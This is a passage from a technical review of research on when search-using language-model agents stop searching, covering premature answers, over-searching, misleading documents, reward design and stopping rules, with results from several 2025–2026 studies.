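The proposed remedy, β-GRPO, trains the agent to search only when it is confident. In ordinary training, Search-R1 gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. β-GRPO measures confidence as the lowest token probability in the agent's search queries, and gives the reward only if the answer is correct and this probability is above 0.4.

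Wu and colleagues trained two copies of a 3-billion-parameter version of Search-R1, one with the ordinary reward and one with the new reward. The new reward cut under-searching from 42.0% to 34.7% of steps without a search and over-searching from 21.1% to 19.9% of searches. Average accuracy on seven question sets rose from 30.9% to 34.4%. An untrained model given the new reward failed to learn to search effectively.

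This experiment shows that the reward affects under-searching, but it doesn't show that the agent became better at judging which facts it can recall. The probability of a query's words measures the model's confidence in the wording and is only weak evidence of whether the model could recall the fact. A run with no searches also has no query that could fail the threshold, so a correct answer from memory still receives the full reward.

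Better judgment might not prevent premature answers, because agents don't always act on it. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang and colleagues found that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters recognised useless search results but kept searching. Telling the models that the results were useless and giving them a running count didn't make them stop, although Llama-3.1-8B partly followed an explicit rule. These agents searched for too long, but a similar failure to act on judgment could lead an agent to answer too early, even when it recognises that a fact is missing.

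### The order of the first results

A search tool has to put one document first, and agents may give that document too much weight. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, November 2026) tested this with ten models in small invented worlds. Each world has 19 to 29 short documents about fictional people and events, so the models can't answer from memory.

The first page of results always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one that was irrelevant. Only the order of the first two changed. Wrong answers clearly increased for nine of the ten models, by 8 to 66 percentage points, when the document supporting the wrong answer came before the one supporting the right answer. Too many responses were missing to tell whether this also happened with the tenth model, Claude Fable 5.

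The agents' choice of documents to open shows how far early stopping can explain this. The table covers runs with the wrong document first.

| Model | Increase in wrong answers | Runs that opened the right document | Wrong answers in those runs | Wrong answers in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26 points | 58 of 200 | 0% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Next | 35 points | 159 of 200 | 22% | 100% |
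| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 points | 193 of 200 | 69% | 29% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66 points | 181 of 200 | 66% | 100% |

Opus 5 gave the wrong answer only when it hadn't opened the document supporting the right one, which is consistent with it stopping too soon. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always opened that document but still usually answered wrongly, so reading too little can't be its main problem. The last column is unreliable for GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax because it covers only 7 and 19 runs, respectively.

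When Xiao and Yu put all the relevant documents in the prompt, document order had a detectable effect on only one model, Qwen3-Next. This doesn't prove that searching itself makes agents sensitive to order, because the searching agents could also read fewer documents. The prompt contained three documents supporting the right answer and two supporting the wrong one. A searching agent had only three tool calls, enough for one search and two documents. If it opened one document from each side, it had no calls left to resolve the contradiction. Several models declined to choose in most of their runs, which is reasonable in that position.

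### Earlier work on a dead end

Xiao and Yu also tested whether agents persist with a failing approach. They gave an agent a history of ten searches that followed a false trail, then allowed it up to 12 more tool calls. The control condition used an equally long history of irrelevant searches. An agent counted as switching if at least one of its new searches returned mostly useful documents.

Qwen3-Next switched in 87% of runs after the irrelevant history but in 23.5% after the dead end. Seven other models switched 4 to 17 percentage points less often after the dead end, and MiniMax showed no effect. The two histories were the same length, so the content of the dead end must have caused the difference. Telling agents that someone else had done the earlier work had no detectable effect.

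Switching measures where agents search, but a further experiment gives a better indication of when they stop. The search tool steered an agent's first five searches towards the dead end and worked normally from the sixth. Opus 5 reached a sixth search in 99.5% of runs, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached one in 21.5% and Qwen3-Next in 12.5%. Many agents therefore stopped searching before they had a fair chance of finding the answer. Some may have used up their 12 calls on opening documents, and without a control condition it isn't clear how many would have stopped as early after five useful searches.

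A user's wrong guess can also narrow a search. When the question came with a wrong name and a request to check it, GPT-5.6 Luna put that name in 79% of its queries, compared with 14% without the guess. With the guess, it was 55.5 percentage points less likely to retrieve any document supporting the right answer, and its accuracy fell by 43.5 points. The search tool ranked documents by the words they shared with the query, so queries containing the wrong name tended to return documents about the wrong person. Opus 5 and two Claude Sonnet models showed no detectable loss of accuracy.

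Telling agents to look for evidence against their leading answer raised Luna's accuracy by 30 points but lowered MiniMax's by 10.5, even though MiniMax opened more of the opposing evidence. Finding the missing evidence was enough to help Luna, but MiniMax's problem was how it used the evidence.

### The timing of search results

Some agents run several searches at once, and the results arrive at different times. An agent that acts on the first results may misjudge what is missing. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Scheduler Is a Hidden Retriever*, tested this in October 2026 by giving agents the same six documents in different orders. They held back another document that was needed to answer the question but could still be found by searching. After two or six documents had arrived, the agent had to either answer or use its only search.

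One question was which of two film directors had died first. In one run, the agent received a page naming one of the directors early on, so it searched for his biography and found the date of his death. In another run, the agent received the page late and used its only search to find out who the director was, so it ended up with his name but not the date.

The table shows how waiting for all six documents changed the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which took notes as documents arrived. 2Wiki is another set of multi-fact questions.

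| Questions | Runs with a search | Searches that found the missing document | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2Wiki, comparing two chains of facts | −10 points | +81 points | +30 points |
| 2Wiki, following one chain | −13 | +55 | +17 |
| HotpotQA | −25 | +35 | +4 (−1 to 8) |
| MuSiQue | −24 | +15 | −1 (−4 to 2) |

Agents searched more often when they decided early than when they waited, but their searches were poorly targeted. On the comparison questions, they found the missing document in only 13% of runs when they decided early, compared with 80% when they waited. GPT-5.6 Luna also made fewer but better searches when it waited.

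Every set of six documents lacked one that the question needed, so any agent that answered without searching answered prematurely. Waiting to decide made such answers more common. Agents that decided early ended up with incomplete evidence more often, but this was because they had wasted their one search, not because they had chosen to stop.

How an agent read the documents also mattered. On the comparison questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash almost never searched when it read all six documents together, and it answered 66% correctly. When it took notes on them one at a time, it usually found the missing document and answered 90% correctly. The six documents were the same in both conditions, so the reading procedure must have affected whether the agent noticed that one was missing.

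The order in which the first documents arrived also had a lasting effect on whether agents chose to search again. After all six documents had arrived, Ren and colleagues asked agents that had already made an early decision whether they would now search or answer. The decisions differed more often between two runs with different arrival orders than between two runs with the same order, by 3 to 15 points depending on the question set.

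Deciding early was no longer a disadvantage in the only test that allowed a second search, which used 100 of the 2Wiki one-chain questions. GPT-5.6 answered 43.6% correctly when it first decided after two documents and 40.9% when it first decided after all six. The harm from early decisions in the main experiment may therefore depend on the unusually strict limit of one search. The experimenters also chose when the agent had to decide, so the study measures the effect of deciding early but doesn't explain why an agent that was free to wait would do so.

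### Documents that state a false answer

*DRNOISE* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that a document can make an agent stop early. Each of the benchmark's 100 tasks has two chains of records that lead to the right answer, but no single record states it. For example, an agent may have to combine certificates and delivery logs to find out which supplier met two conditions. The experimenters run each task twice, and the second time they add one ordinary-looking document that states a wrong answer directly.

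When a false document was present, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 15.7% for GPT-5.4, from 96.3% to 26.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from 88.7% to 1.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Most of the new errors repeated the document's false claim.

With the false document in the collection, GPT-5.4 averaged 4.5 searches per task instead of 7.1, and it retrieved a complete chain of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. Nothing else in the collection had changed, so the false document caused the model to search less. It may have done so both by seeming to answer the question and by pushing other documents down the results.

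*DRNOISE* includes a simple model of this failure. Suppose an agent has read a false claim and needs to complete *m* more stages of searching to refute it. Before each stage, it stops with probability *s* and repeats the false claim. It gets past one stage with probability 1 − *s* and past all of them with probability (1 − *s*)ᵐ, so

probability of a false answer = 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵐ

Suppose a leaflet wrongly calls Weir Bridge the longest in Ellerby. To refute it, an agent needs the length of Weir Bridge and the length of one longer bridge, so *m* = 2. If the agent has a 30% chance of stopping before each stage, it repeats the false claim with probability 1 − 0.7² = 51%. With five stages, the probability is 83%. If the chance of stopping is only 10%, the probability is still 41% with five stages and 65% with ten.

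Raising the search limit doesn't help, because an agent that has stopped won't use the extra searches. The formula also assumes that every search makes progress and that the agent always answers correctly once it has refuted the claim. If only half the searches made progress, the 51% in the example would rise to 71%, even with no limit on searches.

The benchmark's data don't test this formula, because nobody estimated *s* or *m* from the runs. In the GPT-5.4 run used for most of the detailed analysis, the agent switched to the false answer on 84% of the tasks it had solved without the false document. That rate fits either a 60% chance of stopping at each of two stages or a 26% chance at each of six.

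Stopping too soon doesn't explain every failure. In 10 of the 68 tasks where GPT-5.4 switched to the false answer, it had already retrieved a complete chain of records. In two of the three runs that the experimenters read closely, an explicit refutation appeared before the agent gave the false answer.

The experimenters then tried several changes, all with GPT-5.4 and with the false document present.

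| Change | Correct answers out of 100 | Previously solved tasks that switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 84% |
| Told to verify the answer and keep searching | 28 | 69% |
| Told to check summaries against records | 67 | 20% |
| Told to cite two records before answering | 64 | 21% |
| One chain replaced by a document stating the right answer | 63 | 36% |
| All the task's records supplied, with no searching | 91 | – |

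The general instruction to keep searching helped much less than a warning about summaries. The warning suited this trap, so it may not protect agents from other kinds of false document. It changed both how long the agent searched and how it weighed its evidence. In the last condition, which supplied all the records, GPT-5.4 gave the false answer on only 8 of the 100 tasks. It could usually resolve the contradiction once it had the records, but supplying them removed both the chance to stop early and the difficulty of finding them.

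### Rewards for the final answer

A common method of reinforcement learning, GRPO, has the agent attempt each question several times and compares the rewards, which often depend only on the final answer. If *r* is the reward for one attempt, its advantage is

*A* = (*r* − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose two attempts at the Ellerby question both answer Station Bridge, one after finding all three lengths and the other after finding two and guessing. Both get the same reward and the same advantage, so training doesn't favour the complete search.

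Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *DR-MMSearchAgent* that this causes "premature interaction collapse" in agents that answer questions about images. They cite an earlier agent, MMSearch-R1, which settled into using its tools for only about two turns. Their alternative accounts for the length of each attempt when calculating its advantage, and adds a small bonus that favours fewer tool calls when the answer is right and more when it is wrong.

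These changes, together with new training questions and a model that condenses search results, raised accuracy on one test set from 57.7% to 66.8%. The new questions accounted for 2 points and the length-based advantage for nearly 4 more. The finished agent averaged 9 turns, while a version with the bonus settings at zero averaged 10 but scored only 63.4%, so the gain in accuracy didn't come just from longer runs.

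The diagnosis has a serious confound. Wang and colleagues note that the earlier agent's training questions were mainly designed for at most two turns of tool use. An agent trained on them could learn to stop after two turns, regardless of the reward, because it rarely needed a third.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MultiAgent-OPD*, changed the reward more directly. In their system, one model plays three roles: a leader that assigns subtasks, searchers that gather evidence, and an answerer. Normally, a separately trained teacher model guides the searchers' training word by word. When a reward for the final answer replaced that guidance, the searchers made no searches in 20,000 test runs, yet more than 99% of the runs still contained reports from them. Accuracy was 17.8%, compared with 38.7% for the full method and 28.6% for the untrained system.

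The result comes from a small, 4-billion-parameter model, and the study doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. A team also makes the reward harder to learn from, since a searcher gets the same reward whether or not the leader uses its report. In a simpler system with one searcher and one answerer, Sun and colleagues based 90% of the searcher's reward on the final answer and 10% on whether it had searched. That system kept searching, about 2.9 times per question, and scored 36.1%.

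*ASTRA* (2026), which covers tool use in general, shows that the choice of reward can strongly affect the length of a run. It compares three training set-ups that differ only in their reward: the share of subtasks solved (recall), the number solved per tool call (precision), or the F1 combination of the two. Runs grew longer with recall alone until training collapsed, and quickly became much shorter with precision alone. F1 avoided both extremes, but it can still favour an incomplete search. For example, an agent that finds two of the three Ellerby lengths in two calls scores 0.80, while one that finds all three in six calls scores 0.67.

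Reinforcement learning doesn't always shorten searches. Over 77 training updates, the image-search agent in *VGR-Searcher* (2026) went from 64 to 76 turns per run while its average reward rose from 0.43 to 0.60. Similarly, the trained agents in SeekBench answered without good evidence in far fewer runs than the untrained base model. The 7-billion-parameter version of one of these agents, Search-R1, made more searches than necessary in half of its MuSiQue runs, even though its training reward depended on the final answer.

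These findings can all be true if an agent trained with final-answer rewards learns to search about as much as its training questions require. A base model that hardly searches would learn to search more, while an agent trained on two-step questions would be unlikely to learn a third step. To test this explanation, researchers could train copies of one model with the same reward, some on questions that need few search steps and others on questions that need many, then compare how much evidence each copy has found when it answers a new set of questions.

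## Methods for deciding when to stop searching

An agent should keep searching as long as the expected improvement in its answer is worth more than the searches cost. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *SearchHorizonBench*, turn this rule into a comparison of two ways to continue from the same point in a run. If *p*_S is the probability of a right answer after more searching and *p*_T is the probability after answering now, the expected gain from searching is

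Δ = *p*_S − *p*_T

Suppose that searching uses *n* thousand extra tokens, and that λ is the price of a thousand tokens as a fraction of the value of a correct answer. The agent should search when

Δ > λ · *n*

Ning and colleagues mostly use a λ of 0.005, which means an extra thousand tokens must raise the chance of a correct answer by at least half a percentage point to be worth using. This setting suits someone who pays a tenth of a cent per thousand tokens and values a correct answer at 20 cents.

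On 400 multi-fact questions, an agent running DeepSeek's Flash model answered 69.38% correctly when it had to answer at once and 73.56% when it could search first, a gain of 4.18 points. Its average token use rose from 1,069 to 6,829. With a penalty of 0.5 points per 1,000 tokens, the extra tokens subtracted 2.88 points, so searching was worthwhile on average. If the penalty were twice as large, it would be 5.76 points, more than the gain, and the agent should answer at once.

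The gain from searching also changes during a run. Suppose an agent has found two of Ellerby's three footbridges and would name the longer one, which is right two-thirds of the time. If it has a 60% chance of finding the third bridge, the gain from searching is 0.6 × ⅓ = 0.2, or 20 points. After many failed searches, that chance might fall to 5%, which reduces the gain to 1.7 points. If the penalty for searching is still 2.88 points, the agent should answer.

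That answer would be premature because one length is still missing. The rule therefore allows premature answers, and under it the agent should even give them when it already knows the answer from memory. A user who needs complete evidence has to count completeness as part of the answer's value. Ning and colleagues do something similar on 96 DeepSearchQA tasks, scoring lists by F1 so that missing items reduce the reward.

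The gain also has to cover all the searches that may follow, not just the next one. An agent that needs a film director's date of death may first have to find out who the director was. Finding the name doesn't improve the answer by itself, so an agent that looked only one search ahead would stop before it reached the date. Ning and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing the agent up to three more searches.

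### Why the gain is hard to predict

An ordinary run shows only the result of the choice the agent made. Ning and colleagues saved the state of each run and continued it under both choices, typically four times per choice, because a model can give different answers from the same starting point. The benchmark contains 45,632 continuations covering 3,168 questions.

On one question, about where Leonard Nathan was born, the agent was right in one of four attempts without searching and in all four with searching, an observed gain of 75 percentage points. Four attempts are too few to measure the gain precisely. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success with or without searching, luck alone would give the observed gain a standard deviation of about 35 points.

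To remove the effect of luck, Ning and colleagues estimate the square of each gain using only products of results from different attempts. If *a* of four attempts with searching and *b* of four without it are right, the estimate is

Δ² ≈ *a*(*a* − 1)/12 + *b*(*b* − 1)/12 − 2 · (*a*/4) · (*b*/4)

For the Nathan question, this gives 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, slightly less than the 0.56 from squaring the observed gain. Over 1,632 test questions, the average estimate was 0.0490 and the average gain was 5.7 points. The variance of the gains is therefore 0.0490 − 0.0568² = 0.0458, which gives a standard deviation of 21.4 points. Searching helps on some questions far more than on others, so a good prediction of the gain would be useful.

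None of the predictors they tested came close to providing one.

| Basis of the prediction | Share of the variance in gains explained |
|---|---|
| A model's own forecast | −68.6% |
| The forecast, corrected using past results | −0.2% |
| The forecast and observable features of the run | 0.1% |
| The question's source, type and number of steps | 1.5% |

A negative share means the predictions were worse than assuming the average gain for every question. The last predictor did best, but it uses information that a deployed agent wouldn't normally have.

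The corrected forecasts had 16.2% lower squared error in predicting whether the agent would succeed, and 99.9% of the reduction came from judging each question's overall difficulty better. But difficulty doesn't determine the gain from searching. An agent might have a 95% chance of success on one question and a 10% chance on another, and gain nothing from searching on either.

More training data made little difference. With 1,100 training questions, the best predictor explained 0.7% of the variance (95% interval −1.8% to 3.1%). The predictors were mostly simple regressions, so a stronger model trained for this purpose might do better.

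Ning and colleagues also estimated the benefit of better predictions. For each question, they gave a selection rule the results of two attempts with searching and two without, then scored its choice on other attempts. At the usual token price, the rule scored 2.49 points higher than the better of always searching and always answering immediately. This figure doesn't account for the tokens used in the four attempts that guided the choice.

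A rule based on agreement between two answers did worse. The agent answers twice without searching, accepts the answer if the two agree, and otherwise searches. This can let errors through, because a model can easily make the same wrong guess twice. The answers agreed 65% of the time, which saved 3,451 tokens per question compared with always searching, but the two attempts used 2,210. The net saving of 1,241 tokens was worth 0.62 points, while accuracy fell by 1.87 points, so the rule lost 1.25 points overall.

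### A record of findings and a programmed stop

An agent can also decide when to stop by checking whether its recent searches have found anything new, without predicting the gain from another search. *The Context Gathering Decision Process* (Kausik, Swaminathan and Kallus, 2026) describes search as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions in which the agent sees only part of its world. The document collection is the hidden part, and each search reveals some of it but carries a penalty. The agent tries to maximize its chance of success minus the total penalty, as in the value-of-search rule.

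Agents usually keep their past searches and results in a history that grows until old material drops out. Kausik and colleagues replace that history with a short record of facts found and questions still open. Each round then has four steps:

1. The software checks whether the search has stalled.
2. The agent reads the record and chooses a search.
3. The search tool returns its results.
4. A separate model call adds new facts to the record, closes any question they answer and adds new questions. It keeps at most six items and discards the raw results.

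For Ellerby, the record might contain the lengths of Mill Bridge and Station Bridge and the open question "How long is Weir Bridge?" An agent that sees this question every round should be less likely to forget it.

The stall check doesn't use a language model. It compares the words in the latest query, *A*, with those in an earlier one, *B*:

similarity = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The queries "Weir Bridge length" and "Weir Bridge span" have two of their four distinct words in common, so their similarity is 0.5. The check also calculates the fraction of returned passages that are new to the run. If similarity stays high and the fraction of new passages stays low for several rounds, the software makes the agent answer.

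Because the check requires both conditions, an agent can reword an earlier query without triggering it if doing so finds new passages. But the check can miss a stalled search, because differently worded queries may keep returning the same passages.

Kausik and colleagues tested the record in four agent programs, all running GPT-4o-mini, on questions about long conversations, Wikipedia and code. They also wiped the programs' memory after each round to see how much the programs depended on it. The table gives the results on MuSiQue, the Wikipedia questions that require several facts, as scored by GPT-4o.

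| Agent program | Usual memory | Memory wiped | Record written as free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRCoT | 14.4% | 9.0% | 25.9% |
| ReAct | 29.6% | 12.2% | 36.8% |
| MemGPT | 31.4% | 30.6% | 34.4% |
| Iter-RetGen | 37.1% | – | 39.6% |

Kausik and colleagues report an 11.4-point gain for IRCoT, the largest in any of the 12 combinations of program and question set. In two other combinations, the score was slightly lower with the record than without it.

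Keeping the record in free text worked better than using a fixed format with labelled fields in nearly every combination. In some settings, more than half of the open questions in the fixed-format record were entries such as "no evidence", which give the agent nothing to search for.

The largest reported reduction in token use from the stall check was 39%, with IRCoT on the code questions. Kausik and colleagues compared the check with asking GPT-4o-mini whether the search had stalled.

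| Stopping check | Change in accuracy | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed check | +16.2 points | −39% |
| Model, told to be cautious about stopping | −3.3 points | +159% |
| Model, neutral instructions | −5.0 points | −56% |

A check that only ends runs earlier would not normally raise accuracy by 16 points. IRCoT also did better on the code questions when its memory was wiped, so its long history was probably harming its answers. Across three programs, the check raised accuracy by an average of 6.9 points on the code questions, 2.8 on MuSiQue and 1.1 on the conversations.

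The stall check reduces repetitive searching but can't keep an agent from answering too soon, though the record might. In one ordinary MemGPT run, the agent had to name the performer at a birthday concert. It searched once, declared the question unanswerable and stopped, although the answer was Matt Patterson. Kausik and colleagues suggest that an open question in the record would have made the agent less likely to stop. However, they measured answer quality and token use, not how often needed evidence was still missing when the agent stopped.

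When a search stops finding new relevant documents, the collection may still contain some that the agent's queries were too poor to find. Testing for this requires a method that doesn't depend on those queries, such as estimating recall from a random sample of the collection.

### Judging results and acting on the judgment

GPT-4o-mini may have been a poor stopping check because it misjudged its search results, or because it judged them correctly but didn't act on that judgment. Zhang and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, using tens of thousands of runs with a search tool that they could make fail.

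Each HotpotQA question had its own collection of ten paragraphs. When the search tool failed, it returned a paragraph from a different question's collection. The tool failed throughout some runs and recovered after one to three failures in others. In the remaining runs, it either worked at first and failed later, or never failed. After each result, the experimenters copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the result was useful. The agent's own conversation did not include this exchange, so the question couldn't affect its next action.

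The agents judged a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most of the models also recognised a relevant paragraph as useful 77% to 98% of the time when they first retrieved it, so they weren't simply calling everything useless. Qwen2.5-7B was the exception, at 57%.

Yet the agents rarely stopped. For runs in which the tool never worked, the table shows how often the agents answered after judging five results in a row useless. The other columns give average accuracy over six patterns of failure and recovery.

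| Model | Answered after five useless results | Accuracy, unaided | Accuracy, budget stated | Accuracy, enforced stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 of 122 | 19.2% | 32.8% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 of 282 | 26.3% | 31.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 292 | 44.8% | 46.4% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19 of 284 | 50.9% | 58.1% | 57.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 284 | 50.1% | – | 59.8% |

Continuing might have been reasonable if the agents expected later searches to succeed. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked three of the models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately, which is the comparison the value-of-search rule requires. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 decision points where its own estimates favoured answering, and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443. At least in these models, judging the evidence and acting on that judgment are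 evidently separate abilities.

To check whether agents that do stop are responding to the evidence or just to the number of steps taken, Zhang and colleagues compared decisions at the same step. They calculated

P(answer | every result so far judged useless) − P(answer | latest result judged useless, an earlier one useful)

An agent that always stops at step six scores zero, because both groups stop at the same step. An agent that responds to a growing run of useless results scores above zero. The four open-weight models scored between −0.11 and −0.02 when unaided. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only unaided model whose stopping partly followed the evidence, as judged by a similar measure based on when the tool failed.

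Changing the prompt mostly changed when agents stopped. When the prompt stated the eight-action budget, the three smaller models usually waited until their last action to answer. When the experimenters doubled the budget, those models answered on the sixteenth action and made roughly twice as many calls to a failing tool, without becoming more accurate.

Two changes reduced fruitless searching but increased premature answering. When Qwen3-8B was told that it could also answer from memory, it answered before seeing any real result in 55% of the runs where the tool would have recovered after three failures. With its thinking mode switched on, Qwen3-32B did the same in 47% of the runs where the tool would have recovered after two failures.

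Under the enforced stop in the table, the software allows the agent only a final answer after five consecutive results that the agent judges useless. This raised accuracy for every model in the table by 2.6 to 9.7 points, and doubling the budget didn't delay the stop. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 11 points when the tool failed throughout, but its 2-point gain across all six patterns could have been due to chance.

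How well the enforced stop works depends on how well its limit suits the search tool. In a further test, the tool started working again after five failures, just as the rule ended the search. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 41.0% without the rule to 19.7% with it, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 42.7% to 29.0%.

A program can detect a failing tool without using a language model. One that marked results as useless when they shared few words with the question did about as well as the three smaller models' own judgments. Like Kausik and colleagues' stall check, this suggests that a simple signal can be enough if the software acts on it.

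The experiment doesn't directly test over-searching as defined here, because an agent with a broken tool never obtains sufficient evidence. The enforced stop prevents fruitless searches by making the agent answer without that evidence. For instance, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right in 114 of the 284 cases where the rule made it answer after five useless results from a tool that never worked. It had to answer from memory or guess. Forced answers like these don't count as premature, but their evidence was no more complete than that of premature answers. Zhang and colleagues reported accuracy, tool calls and stopping behaviour, but not evidence recall.

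Stopping a fruitless search also doesn't fix the reason it failed. In the BrowseComp-Plus comparison by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 made 90 searches for one question and tried 54 new directions, including the game *Animal Crossing*, without finding the author it needed. Stopping at search 20 would have saved 70 searches, but the author would still have been missing. Liu, Zhu and colleagues recommend better query reformulation for searches that find nothing and stopping rules for searches that still find a little.

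### Training on pairs that differ in one fact

Training could teach a model to stop when it has the facts it needs. Rewarding confident queries encourages this only indirectly, because it doesn't show the model which missing fact should keep it searching. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trains models on pairs of almost identical histories, one with a decisive fact and one without it.

Their main test is medical diagnosis. One model plays a doctor asking questions, another plays the patient, and a third gives a diagnosis. The model that they train only decides, after each answer, whether to stop and request the diagnosis. They build its training examples as follows:

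1. Measure how often the third model gives the right diagnosis after each question and answer.
2. Find an exchange that raises this success rate by at least 50 percentage points, and label the history up to that exchange "stop".
3. Replace only that exchange with one that leaves the success rate below 30%, and label the new history "continue".
4. Have GPT-4o write a reason for each label, then train the model to produce the reason and the decision.

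For the Ellerby question, both histories in a pair might contain the same two bridge lengths. One would end with the length of Weir Bridge and the other with the year it opened. Both histories would have the same number of searches, so a model couldn't tell them apart by counting.

Ordinary training examples allow that shortcut. In three conversations that Liu, Qu and colleagues examined closely, a model trained on ordinary examples became more likely to stop as the conversation got longer, whatever the patient had said, whereas one trained on the pairs became much more likely to stop once the patient gave the decisive answer.

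Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on conversations built from 1,233 diagnosis problems. On 100 new problems, it beat a policy of always stopping after a fixed number of questions equal to the model's average. It did so by a wider margin than the same model without this training or a version trained on ordinary examples. Its advantage was smaller on 200 dermatology problems, a type it hadn't trained on, but the other two models did worse there than the fixed policy.

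Training with written reasons had mixed effects. In a test on 102 histories with and without the decisive exchange, the untrained model made the right decision 56.7% of the time. Training on pairs without reasons raised this to 84.9%, while training with reasons raised it to only 66.3%. Liu, Qu and colleagues suspect that the model trained without reasons had overfitted to this kind of conversation. A classifier using the models' internal states did best on the model trained with reasons, but it was tested on only about 30 cases and the uncertainty intervals overlap.

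The method's "continue" examples discourage early answers, and its "stop" examples discourage unnecessary questions. The third model's success rate also directly tests whether that model had enough information. But the published results don't give separate rates for stopping too early and too late, and there is no list of needed facts for measuring completeness.

The main measure of good timing also leaves out some tasks. It counts how often the model stops at the first exchange that raises success by 50 points, and excludes conversations without such a jump. It would exclude the Ellerby question, because an agent that names the longest bridge it has found so far is right one-third of the time after finding one length, two-thirds after two and always after three, so no single length adds 50 points.

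*CaRT* also tested the model on mathematical problems, where it had to decide when to stop reasoning. The model scored higher while using fewer tokens. Neither test involved searching a document collection. The closest evidence from documents comes from the refusal training described earlier, where training on matched pairs with and without a key fact made a model much less likely to answer when that fact was missing.

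### Training agents to search longer and check their answers

Forced continuation and the revisit tool change an agent's search by adding prompts or tools. In *WebSeer*, He, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead train a model to search longer without being told to. They argue that agents often settle for a plausible answer without checking it.

The training method of He and colleagues has two stages. In the first, a model searches and proposes an answer, and a second model uses the same tools to check it. They keep the check only if its verdict is correct. If the answer is wrong, the first model continues with the verdict in its history. They then fine-tune the model on the runs that eventually reach a verified correct answer, which include recoveries from mistakes as well as first-try successes.

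The second stage is reinforcement learning in which the model can submit several answers to the same question. After each one it receives a score *r* from 0 to 1 for how well the words match the correct answer, and it can continue if the score is too low. The reward for correctness is

*r* · α^*T*

where *T* is the number of submissions and α is a discount of at most 1. If α were 0.9, a fully correct answer would earn 0.9 on the first submission and 0.73 on the third. The model therefore has a reason to check its answer before submitting it.

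The table shows models of three sizes before training and after fine-tuning, and the largest also after reinforcement learning. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions. Tool calls include searching, opening web pages and running code.

| Model and stage | HotpotQA accuracy | Tool calls | SimpleQA accuracy | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 44.7% | 4.3 | 41.0% | 4.2 |
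| 3B, fine-tuned | 41.2% | 12.4 | 49.1% | 11.5 |
| 7B, before training | 52.0% | 3.0 | 51.6% | 3.2 |
| 7B, fine-tuned | 46.1% | 9.2 | 50.4% | 11.1 |
| 14B, before training | 62.9% | 3.6 | 65.4% | 3.8 |
| 14B, fine-tuned | 68.8% | 13.4 | 76.2% | 10.8 |
| 14B, after reinforcement learning | 70.9% | 7.9 | 78.9% | 8.6 |

Fine-tuning made every model use its tools much more, but only the largest model became more accurate on both sets, and the 7-billion-parameter model became less accurate on both. Reinforcement learning then cut the largest model's tool calls on HotpotQA by 41% and raised its accuracy by two points. Many of the extra calls after fine-tuning were therefore probably unnecessary. With live web search, the finished model scored 72.3% on HotpotQA and 90.0% on SimpleQA.

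Allowing several submissions per question during training improved test scores. A version trained to submit only one scored 67.3% on HotpotQA and 76.0% on SimpleQA. In the tests, every model could submit only one answer and received no score before submitting it, so even the model trained with several submissions had to decide on its own when to stop.

He and colleagues also varied the share of training runs that needed several attempts. Raising this share increased tool use but didn't always improve accuracy. This fits the idea that agents learn to search about as much as in their training examples. More searching also didn't help on every question set. On MuSiQue, the finished model scored 35.0% with a local Wikipedia collection, slightly below the 36.9% for a Search-R1 model of the same size.

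He and colleagues designed the first stage to reduce premature answers, and the second seems to have reduced over-searching. But they measured only accuracy and tool calls, and an agent that makes eight calls can still miss a needed document. HotpotQA marks the paragraphs that support each answer, so they could have checked whether the extra calls found more of these paragraphs.
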